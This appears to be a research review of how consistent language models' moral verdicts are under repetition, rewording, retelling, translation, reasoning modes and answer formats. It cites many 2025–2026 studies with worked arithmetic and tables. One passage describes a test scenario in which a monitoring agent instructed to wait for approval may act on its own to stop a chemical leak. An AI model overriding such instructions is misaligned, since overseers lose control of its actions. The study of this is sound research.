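| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the model gives the same answer each time a wording is repeated, but the opposite answer when the wording changes. Removing the random noise has turned a ten-point framing effect into a complete reversal. Among people, a ten-point gap can mean that only 10 in every 100 changed their answer.

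At temperature 0, rewording a case reverses the model's verdict only if it moves the share of people who say "wrong" across 50%. If 70% of people say "wrong" under one wording and 60% under the other, the model outputs "wrong" both times and the framing effect disappears. If the shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across many cases, a ten-point shift flips the model's verdict on about 10% of cases and leaves the rest unchanged. The average effect is still ten points, but all of it now falls on the close cases, which are probably the ones on which people most want advice.

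In both the Göttingen switch case and the Asian disease problem, the majority changed sides between versions, so a model that had learned those responses would reverse its verdict every time the version changed. But in the earlier two-case study that Wiegmann and colleagues review, a large majority accepted the switch in either order, so the model would accept it both times and be less affected by order than the people were.

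Real models will not learn the human figures this exactly. If the training text contains few examples of either wording, a network may treat both as the same question, which would reduce the framing effect. This is less likely for common contrasts, such as lives saved versus lives lost.

### What separates a language model from a fitted formula

The verdict the model settles on is closer to a majority vote than to the verdict of a single judge, which the arithmetic above assumes. A majority can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three people agree that an act is wrong exactly when it is both harmful and deliberate. Ann thinks a particular act was both, Ben thinks it was harmful but accidental, and Cara thinks it was deliberate but harmless. Two of the three say it was harmful, two say it was deliberate, and two say it was not wrong. A model that gave the majority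 answer to each question would break a rule that all three accept, while a formula fitted to Ann's choices would not.

A formula also uses a fixed list of facts, so the order in which a participant reads them cannot affect its output. A language model has no such list, and replacing a word with a near-synonym can change its verdict. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* notes that Delphi called "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Delphi's training data probably contained different associations with the two words, though a philosopher could perhaps defend the distinction.

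Developers then train the model further, usually in part by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. This changes its answers in ways that have little to do with how people's verdicts are distributed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises evidence that rewarding preferred answers makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to how often it is right, even when its accuracy improves. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), training a model to follow instructions has much the same effect as lowering its temperature. Both narrow the range of its output and make it worse at predicting human text. A chatbot may therefore give nearly the same verdict every time even at temperature 1. But unlike lowering the temperature, this later training need not favour the answer that most people gave.

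Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the spread of models' moral verdicts with the spread of people's. They collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, along with 51,776 verdicts from its members. To keep the models from recalling the forum's answers, they had a model rewrite each post and discarded any post the model could still trace to the forum. They asked each of ten models for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given. At temperature 1, the best models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The models did well where people nearly all agreed, but where people split about evenly, the gap for the GPT models was about 34 points, and the models often defaulted to one verdict, usually "acceptable".

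With about 32 verdicts on each side, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 points on an evenly split dilemma, so even a perfect imitator would not have scored zero. The models' gap was 34 points, which means they gave their preferred answer about 84% of the time on questions that split people evenly. This can't be denoising, because an evenly split question has no majority answer to recover. The models' preference for "acceptable" must have come from somewhere else, quite possibly from the later training.

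A slight human leaning can also become an extreme one in a model. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models rated a character called Person X in stories about three professions, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. In the butcher story, the median human rating was 3.5, with ratings spread widely around the midpoint. GPT-4o's median was 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1. In the construction worker story, the human median was 4, and Claude's was 1.5. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be less extreme.

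### Models against single annotators

Researchers often compare a model with individual annotators, the people who label texts or cases, but annotators disagree a good deal about moral questions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose the better of two actions in each of 100 everyday dilemmas, and any two of them agreed about two thirds of the time. They agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person described, so they had mostly understood the stories in the same way. Many studies combine such answers into a single label by majority vote. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) does this too, but treats the result as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

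A model can easily beat a single annotator at predicting the majority view. If two annotators agree two thirds of the time, and every annotator has the same chance of siding with the general majority on every dilemma, that chance is about 79%. A program that always gave the majority answer would beat the typical annotator by about 21 percentage points without any insight into ethics. Even a vote among three annotators would match the general majority only about 88% of the time.

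The largest comparison tests whether models can recognise moral content in a text, which is a simpler task than judging whether anyone acted wrongly. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) uses over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts that nearly 700 people had labelled for appeals to care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) did the same task and typically ranked among the best 25% of annotators. On average, the people missed 52.7% of the moral content and the models missed 19.4%, but the models raised more false alarms (16.1% compared with 10.1%).

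These error rates depend on knowing which texts really contain moral content. Skorski and Landowska estimated this from the labels themselves, using a statistical method that gives more weight to annotators who tend to agree with the consensus. They included the model as an annotator, and each text had only two or three human labels, so the model's own answer had a real influence on the "truth" they scored it against. An independent expert reviewed a selection of texts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and sided with the models in most cases. But because of how these texts were selected, the review couldn't measure how much moral content the models missed.

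*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about models that find more moralising than experts do. Three experts, two student assistants with only a few months of experience, and several models judged whether passages were moralising. The experts agreed with one another more than the students or the models did, and the models' answers were closer to the students'. The models called 59% of the passages moralising, which the researchers describe as a more liberal tendency. The models' disagreement with the experts does not look like random noise in the experts' labels.

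### The same verdict with different motives

A fitted formula keeps the judge's weights, but a language model can match people's verdicts without weighing things as they do. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested this with a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. In different versions, the doctor stays silent, tells the hospital, tells a regulator or tells a newspaper. In an earlier German study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's moral character and possible motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to five models and collected 800 responses from each model for each group.

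The models ranked the four versions much as people did. Their average character ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller group, though a correlation across only four averages is weak evidence. The models differed more from people on the motives. The table shows, for the smaller group, how much each rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating of the doctor | People | Range across the five models |
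|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanting to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of the doctor who reported the fraud, but they also suspected the doctor of more hostility towards the colleague and saw no more desire to help others. Every model attributed much more desire to help to the doctor, and none matched the rise in suspected hostility. Russo and colleagues found a similar narrowing in the reasons behind verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common values.

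People also gave the doctor a lower character rating when they suspected hostility. In four of the five models this link was significantly weaker, and in some it was close to zero. Part of the difference may arise because the models often gave the highest possible ratings, which leaves little variation to link to anything. Wu and Dreher studied a single story and did not register their analysis in advance. They also asked for motives and character in the same response, so they cannot tell whether either rating led to the other. Still, their result suggests that a model that matches people on average might differ from them when judging someone with hostile motives. Many people would think less of a doctor who reported a colleague out of spite, but a model whose character ratings barely depend on hostility would probably praise him consistently.

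## Language models asked the same dilemma again, reworded or retold

Models can attribute different motives than people do, as those in Wu and Dreher's study did, and still give steadier verdicts. Researchers have tested models' moral consistency since at least 2023, when Scherrer, Shi and colleagues published MoralChoice. They gave 28 language models moral scenarios, some with a fairly obvious answer and some without, and measured how consistently each model chose. In 2024 Bonagiri and colleagues introduced SaGE (Semantic Graph Entropy), which measures how much a model's answers diverge when the same moral question is reworded. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that SaGE showed even the best models of the time answering equivalent questions differently. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's inconsistent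 advice on trolley problems changed people's judgments, and that people underestimated its influence.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the options flipped 14.3% of a model's verdicts on the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios.

### The same question again

To measure how much verdicts vary when the wording stays the same, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each of their four models judge the unedited Reddit conflicts three times at temperature 0.4. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of the conflicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 94%, Qwen2.5 72B on 90% and DeepSeek V3 on 87%. These models came out between September 2024 and April 2025.

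If a model chooses between two verdicts on a conflict and gives the less common one with probability *q*, three runs fail to be unanimous with probability 3*q*(1 − *q*). Two runs differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is two thirds as often. Two answers from the same model would therefore differ on roughly 3 to 9% of the conflicts. People who rated the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, a week apart, switched sides 14% of the time, but those dilemmas were probably harder than most of the Reddit conflicts.

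Three matching answers say little about any single conflict, since a model that tossed a coin would produce them a quarter of the time. For 200 of the conflicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore collected 15 verdicts from each model and calculated the normalised entropy:

−(1 / ln *K*) · Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *K* is the number of possible verdicts (five in this study) and *p*ₖ is the share of the 15 answers that went to verdict *k*. The result is 0 if all 15 answers agree, 0.15 if one differs and 0.43 if they split 8 to 7 between two verdicts. The averages were 0.04 for GPT-4.1, 0.06 for Claude, 0.09 for Qwen and 0.16 for DeepSeek.

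*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) collected 21 answers to each of 240 short first-person moral stories from newer models, including Claude Opus 5 from July 2026. Depending on the model, all 21 answers agreed on 175 to 223 of the stories. Agreement across 21 answers is a much stricter test than agreement across three. A model that gives its less common answer one time in 20 will produce 21 matching answers only 34% of the time. Even 21 matching answers are compatible with a model that would give the other answer 13% of the time. The study also covers GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, but leaves it out of the pooled figures.

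These figures apply when each question starts a new conversation. Huang and Zhang also inserted a model's less common verdict into a conversation as if the model had just given it, then asked again without adding any argument. The model returned to its usual verdict 53% as often as it gave that verdict in new conversations, and about 40% as often if the inserted verdict came with a written rationale. Someone who repeats a question in the same chat will therefore underestimate how much the model's verdicts vary.

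### Trivial edits and retold stories

For the main experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven altered versions of each conflict. Three made trivial edits by removing a minor sentence, changing a detail such as the weather, or adding a sentence of trivia. Two retold the whole story, and six inserted a sentence that might sway the verdict. The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on these versions. Each verdict was that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that more information was needed. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict in the three unedited runs.

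The three-run noise floor is too high to compare directly with these flip rates, each of which uses one new run. If the model chooses between only two verdicts, giving one with probability *q*, a new run differs from the majority of three earlier runs with probability *q*(1 − *q*)(1 + 4*q*(1 − *q*)). This is between one third and two thirds of the rate at which three runs disagree, and the table's second column gives the resulting range.

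| Model | Three runs disagree | Adjusted noise floor | Trivial edits | Retold story | Persuasive sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

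By this calculation, trivial edits had a small but real effect on three of the four models. DeepSeek's 8.2% is within the range it might show with no edit.

Retelling the stories flipped 24.3% of verdicts, but most of that probably wasn't due to the change of narrator. The original posts are in the first person, and one of the two retellings keeps the first person, removes the Reddit slang and ends with "Am I at fault?" It flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The other retelling, in which a neutral voice describes "the main person", flipped 27.3%, so the change of narrator seems to add only about six points.

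The retold stories also came with different instructions and answer labels. On Reddit, the verdict that clears the narrator means the other party is to blame. One of the first-person prompts defines the corresponding label only as "The main poster is not in the wrong", which is also true when nobody is in the wrong. A model could therefore change its label even if it judged the story the same way. Retelling did shift verdicts from blaming one side towards blaming everyone or no one, as the different labels would lead us to expect. It also made the models' explanations sound more confident.

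### One sentence that reverses a verdict

The persuasive sentences flipped 10.8% of verdicts, more than the trivial edits did. Telling the model that other people thought the narrator was wrong caused the largest average shift, raising the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points. Adding a sentence in which the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong also raised that share, by 1.9 points.

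In one conflict, a man's girlfriend, who often has severe anxiety after drinking caffeine, asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it. She feels judged and worries that she couldn't talk to him if she became anxious later. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he had behaved badly with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," those three models blamed him instead. Claude wrote that he was "overstepping boundaries", and Qwen called him judgmental and unsupportive.

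The man did the same thing in both versions, but a judge could reasonably think a little worse of someone who upset his partner and has no doubts about it. Other persuasive sentences, such as the narrator's admission that this is not the first time, are clearer evidence. The 10.8% therefore mixes reasonable updating with sensitivity to rhetoric, and the experiment can't separate them.

Two people checked 100 of the altered versions, and both judged that every one preserved the core conflict. One noticed unintended changes in 19 versions and the other in 8, and their 75% agreement rate implies that they flagged only one version in common. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the problems as minor, such as a shift in tone or an awkwardly placed sentence, though a shift in tone may still matter in an experiment about how a story is told.

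### Which verdicts flip

Of the flips caused by altered stories, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The rest moved between neighbouring verdicts, for example from "the other party" to "no one". The share that changed the narrator's blame was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen, which rarely used the intermediate verdicts. A study that recorded only whether the narrator was in the wrong would therefore have counted fewer than a third as many flips for GPT-4.1.

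Flips were also more common in ambiguous cases. Verdicts that blamed the other party flipped least (8.9%), followed by those that blamed the narrator (29.8%), and those that blamed everyone or no one flipped most. This ranking is more reliable than the numbers, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the rate for "no one at fault" as 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another. Their category rates also imply an overall flip rate above 18%, since 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, but they report 12.4%.

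A model is somewhat more likely to flip its verdict when a story is edited if its answers to the unedited version were inconsistent. The correlation between normalised entropy and later flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, and the predicted flip rate roughly doubled from the steadiest dilemmas to the most uncertain ones. People similarly contradicted themselves mainly on the close kidney cases.

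Legal questions show the same pattern. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which Choi gave GPT-4.1 2,000 rephrasings of each of five contested legal scenarios. The verdict flipped on no more than 3% of the rephrasings in two scenarios and on 2 to 9% in a third. In the other two it flipped on roughly 30 to 50%, close to a coin toss, so an average over all five would describe none of them well.

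### Changing the instructions, or letting the model think

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the stories the same but changed how they asked for a verdict. Asking the model to explain before giving its verdict, instead of after, changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the original instructions into the system message, which developers use to set a model's role, changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1, the steadiest model when asked the same question repeatedly, changed 39% of its verdicts after this move, while Claude changed only 11%. These figures come from just 100 stories per model, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude is unlikely to be due to chance.

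They conclude that how the question is asked matters more than anything else they varied. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the test of instructions used a sample with equal numbers of the four main verdicts. GPT-4.1 had therefore blamed the other party, the most stable verdict, in only a quarter of the sample's stories, compared with over half in the full set. Reweighting their figures to match the full set lowers the flip rate by about a sixth, to roughly 19%. That is still far above the 7.5% for trivial edits, so their conclusion still holds.

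When the models were given the story with no instructions, 55% of verdicts differed from the usual ones. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many responses gave sympathetic advice without judging anyone. But another model sorted these free responses into the five verdicts, and it matched each of two human raters on only about half of a small test set. It was much better at telling whether a response blamed the narrator, so the drop in blame is more reliable than the 55% figure.

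Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models that reason before answering were not much less affected by such details than ordinary models. They tested four reasoning models from early 2025 (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B), and 19.4% of the models' verdicts flipped. Three of the models exposed their written reasoning, which showed that they often rechecked their conclusions, mostly on the same stories as one another. On stories where a model rechecked under every set of instructions, its verdicts agreed 38% of the time, compared with 76% where it never rechecked. Hard stories probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement, so this doesn't show that reasoning makes verdicts less stable.

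Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. The study gave five models 100 scenarios and collected three answers to each in both modes. Reasoning changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Even within one mode, a model's three answers disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so for some models the effect of reasoning is hard to tell from noise. Reasoning more often changed the ethical theory a model cited for its verdict, on 9 to 19% of scenarios.

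The models' reasoning also ranged from an average of 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Claude's answers may have been stable only because it reasoned so little.

Reasoning seemed to bring the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it. The average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. But Madur chose these scenarios for that disagreement, and some of it would disappear if the models merely answered again. On the other 79 scenarios, where the models had all agreed without reasoning, one model disagreed with the rest on four with reasoning on. Reasoning also made three models less likely to change their verdict when only a person's race, age or similar trait changed, though each had been inconsistent on just two or three of ten sets of scenarios without it.

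### Why other studies report such different figures

Madur also wrote two versions of each of ten scenarios and found that every model gave both versions the same verdict in 90 to 100% of cases. He concludes that recent models are much more robust to rewording than earlier research suggested. But with only ten pairs, 90% means one flip, and a model with a true flip rate of 24% would flip at most once in ten pairs about a quarter of the time. Across all five models and both modes, there were 6 flips in 100 comparisons, which is close to the 7.5% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for trivial edits. The scenarios include well-known philosophical cases, so the models may also have learned some of the answers from textbooks.

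*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a larger set of questions. In one, rain is falling on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, and the model must decide which to move under an awning first. Four models answered 262 such questions in two wordings, four times each, and rewording produced no reliable change in how often they put the dog, or its counterpart, first. That rate is averaged over all the questions, so it would stay the same if rewording moved as many verdicts towards the dog as towards the painting.

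Nokhiz and colleagues report the highest rate of contradiction, 78%. They wrote four scenarios and nine questions about each, three in the style of deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), three in the style of utilitarianism (by their effects on well-being) and three in the style of virtue ethics (by the character they express). Three small open models, Mistral 7B (2023), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and GPT-OSS-20B (2025), answered all 36 questions. The researchers and a Gemini-based program then translated each answer into logical statements and checked whether the three answers for the same scenario and theory conflicted.

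The 78% is 7 conflicts in 9 pairs of answers, three pairs from each of the three models, all on one scenario under one theory. In the scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. One question says that the lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and asks whether "this" is correct. Another says that telling her the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect her, and asks whether that is correct. The questions ask about opposite acts and each includes an argument, so they are not two wordings of one question.

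The measure of conflict is also strict. In Llama's answers, whether lying is right depends on motives and consequences, and whether telling the truth is right depends on weighing honesty against protecting her from harm. The researchers count this pair as inconsistent because one statement describes the situation and the other states an obligation, though most readers would take both to mean "it depends". Across their tables, 19 of the 108 pairs (about 18%) conflict, and many scenarios have no conflicts.

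Rewording can have very large effects on some tasks, however. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models as agents that act through software tools. In one scenario, the agent monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It has instructions to wait for approval, but the evidence suggests that it must act now to prevent a spill. The researchers wrote five full paraphrases of the scenario that kept every relevant fact and number, made five versions of each with increasing harm, and ran each combination 100 times at temperature 0.7.

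To separate the effect of wording from chance, they subtract the variation that repeated runs would produce anyway:

effect of wording = *s*² − *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

Here *s*² is the variance of the five paraphrases' rates of acting, *p* is their average and *n* is the number of runs per paraphrase. Suppose the agent acts in 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 of 100 runs under the five wordings. Then *s*² is 0.00625 and the expected noise is 0.0025. The difference, 0.00375, is the variance due to wording, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

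The largest gap between two wordings was 99 points. This is the most extreme of 135 comparisons (nine models, three scenarios and five levels of harm), so it doesn't indicate the typical gap. But it shows that repeating a question can give false reassurance, because an agent that acts in nearly every run under one wording and almost never under another has a noise floor close to zero under both. Similarly, in the earlier arithmetic, repeating the question at low temperature would not have revealed the ten-point framing effect, because the model's answers changed only when the wording did.

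Libert and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers switched back and forth as the harm increased. An observer can check this without knowing the right threshold for acting. No model behaved coherently in all three scenarios, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another.

| Study | What changed | What counted as inconsistent | Repeated runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
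| van Nuenen and Sachdeva, trivial edits | One sentence or detail | Any change among five verdicts | 3 on unedited stories | 7.5% |
| Madur | Wording of ten scenarios | Change in a two-way verdict | 3 | 0–10% per model |
| *When Protection Overrides Consequences* | Wording of 262 questions | Change in the average choice | 4 | No reliable change |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | The argument, and sometimes the act | Conflict between logical summaries of answers | None | 0–78% by scenario, 18% overall |
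| Libert and colleagues | Wording of an agent's task | Gap in how often the agent acts | 100 | Up to 99 points |

In the two studies that reworded everyday or textbook cases and counted changed verdicts, around 6 to 8% of verdicts changed. The much larger figures come from studies that added an argument to the question, used a stricter definition of conflict, or reported the worst case among many.

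### Asking in another language

Translation rewords a dilemma more thoroughly, and it may also bring in different moral norms. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, give the example of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when the story was in English and supported them when it was in Chinese.

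Such a reversal could come from how the model reads the Chinese story or from how it reasons in Chinese. To separate these, Li and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 on all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. They used 847 Reddit conflicts and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection, translating each set into the other language. On the Reddit conflicts, changing the reasoning language moved the share of verdicts against the narrator by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the story language moved it by 3.5 points. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same. The ratio was also about two to one when they translated with Google Translate instead of a language model.

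Almost all the models reasoned in Chinese when told to, but some from Chinese companies kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. Among the models that mostly followed the language instructions, the language of the reasoning still mattered about 1.6 times as much as the language of the story.

Individual verdicts flipped far more often than these averages suggest. The highest flip rate for each model ranged from 16% to 37%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall share of verdicts against the narrator moved by less than 3 points when the story language or the reasoning language changed, but up to 19% of its individual verdicts flipped, so flips in opposite directions must have mostly cancelled out. Li and colleagues ran each combination once, at temperature 0, so they have no baseline flip rate from identical reruns to subtract, and some of these flips may have nothing to do with language. When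 only the reasoning language changed, 19.3% of verdicts flipped overall, but only 2.9% did in the quarter of cases where the two outputs were most alike.

Most models were more lenient in Chinese. They seemed to rank moral considerations, such as harm or loyalty, in much the same order in both languages (an average rank correlation of 0.88), but to set a different threshold for blame. A different threshold would be easier to correct than different values, but correcting it might not be desirable, since a Chinese user may want a verdict that reflects Chinese norms. Bilingual people also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often accepting more harm for a better outcome. For the parents in the example, the verdict depended on the language of the question, and the person asking would have had no way of knowing this.

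## Effects of answer format, option order and question wording on model verdicts

Most tests of models' moral views require an answer in a fixed format, such as "yes" or "no", or the number of the worse option. The format can change the verdict even when the story and its language stay the same. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They found that the way earlier studies presented the options had distorted the results, and concluded that those studies' claims about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld. As with rewording, repeating a question in the same format does not reveal the problem.

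### "No" to a question and "no" to its reverse

The main direct evidence that models can be less consistent than people comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They tested four models, which 404 Media lists as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. According to the 2024 preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, the first of four studies compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. In dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting.

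The second study, with 474 people, also found a yes-no bias. In an example from 404 Media, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" has advised you first to stay and then to go. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in this way, but people did not. In an earlier draft of *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was the exception among the models.

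The third study tested the models and another 491 people on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. PsyPost reported that the models showed both biases again and people showed neither. People's verdicts do change with wording in other experiments, but on these dilemmas, reversing the question affected most of the models in a way that it did not affect people. This is a serious problem for the argument that a model keeps human judgment and drops the variation, because here the models added a new source of variation.

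In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. That would explain why the models have a yes-no bias that people lack. It also fits the Reddit comparison by Russo and colleagues, where models mostly answered "acceptable" to dilemmas that divided people evenly. However, all four models are now old, and four are too few to generalize to other chatbots.

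### Three things in one word

Someone who answers "yes" endorses a proposal, uses the word "yes", and usually picks the option that the question lists first. A bias towards any of these could make a model contradict itself when the question is reversed. Haonan Huang set out to separate them in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 dilemmas, 19 taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good (the "cost-benefit course") and the other follows the rule.

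The experiment tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. It used 1.35 million requests, each in a new conversation at temperature 1. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18 dilemmas.

In the switch case, for example, diverting the train is the cost-benefit choice. Huang changes "approve" to "oppose" in the question and separately changes the order of the two answers, which gives four versions.

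| Question | Answers as listed | Answer that favours diverting | Its place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of diverting the train? | yes or no | yes | first |
| Do you approve of diverting the train? | no or yes | yes | last |
| Do you oppose diverting the train? | yes or no | no | last |
| Do you oppose diverting the train? | no or yes | no | first |

Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model favours diverting when "yes" is the answer that does so, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

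*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

Here *z* estimates the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 (always against diverting) to +1 (always for it), and *b* measures its bias towards answering "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative).

Suppose the model says "yes" to approving 30% of the time, so *p*₊ = 0.30, and "no" to opposing 80% of the time, so *p*₋ = 0.80. An evaluator who asked only the first question would conclude that the model is mostly against diverting, while one who asked only the second would conclude that it is mostly in favour. Together, the two questions give *z* = 0.10, a slight leaning towards diverting, and *b* = −0.50, a strong pull towards "no". If someone asks both questions in separate conversations, the model will say "no" to both 56% of the time (0.70 × 0.80) and "yes" to both 6% of the time (0.30 × 0.20). The difference between these two rates always equals the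 size of *b*, so *b* measures how much more often the model contradicts itself in one direction than in the other.

The pull cancels out of *z* only if it raises one probability by as much as it lowers the other. A model that says "no" to everything has *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1, so *z* = 0. This looks like indifference, though the model might express a clear view in another format.

Huang calculates *b* once with "yes" listed first and once with "no" listed first, to separate bias towards a word from bias towards a position in the list. A bias towards the first or last position changes sign when the order is reversed, so the average of the two values is the word bias and half their difference is the position bias.

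The two remaining possibilities, the word "yes" and the act of affirming, always occur together in a yes-no question. Huang therefore tells the model to reply "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse, while also varying the verb and the order of the answers. Across the eight combinations, each letter stands for "yes" as often as for "no" and comes first as often as last. If the model still tends to affirm both "approve" and "oppose", it is biased towards the affirmative verdict itself.

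### Which pulls the models have

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning showed the largest contrast. With "yes" listed first, its average *b* was −0.91, so it must have said "no" to both questions in at least 91% of pairs. Nearly all of this effect came from the word "no" and its place at the end of the list. The table shows the results for this model and two others. Negative figures mean a tendency to choose "no" or the last answer listed.

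| Model, without reasoning | *b* with "yes" listed first | Pull towards a word | Pull towards a place | Pull towards the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

When "no" comes first, Sonnet's pull towards the last answer partly offsets its pull towards "no", and *b* shrinks to about −0.49 (−0.70 + 0.21). An evaluator could therefore nearly halve the apparent bias by writing "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", without changing the model's moral views. Sonnet's figures are less precise than the others because many of its replies did not follow the required format, and only 43% of the planned sets of yes-no questions were complete.

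GPT-5.6-Luna shows the opposite pattern. Its *b* is close to zero, so it would pass a simple test that reverses the question, but with letters as answer labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58). Huang found the pull again with other labels, including numbers and symbols, at every reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar pull of +0.26 to +0.32, depending on the setting.

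It isn't obvious how worrying Luna's result is. In a yes-no question, the word "yes" expresses the affirmative verdict, so a pull of +0.42 should have shown up in the word figure, which was −0.03. Perhaps a pull towards the word "no" cancelled it, or perhaps the pull appears only when the model has to translate its verdict into a letter. In either case, people who ask Luna plain yes-no questions get answers with little net bias, so the result matters more to evaluators, who often use lettered options.

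The result also depends on the words "approve" and "oppose". When Huang replaced the whole question instead of the verb, as Cheung and colleagues had done, Luna's pull toward yes fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the intervals included zero. The pull therefore looks more like an effect of these two verbs than a general tendency to say yes.

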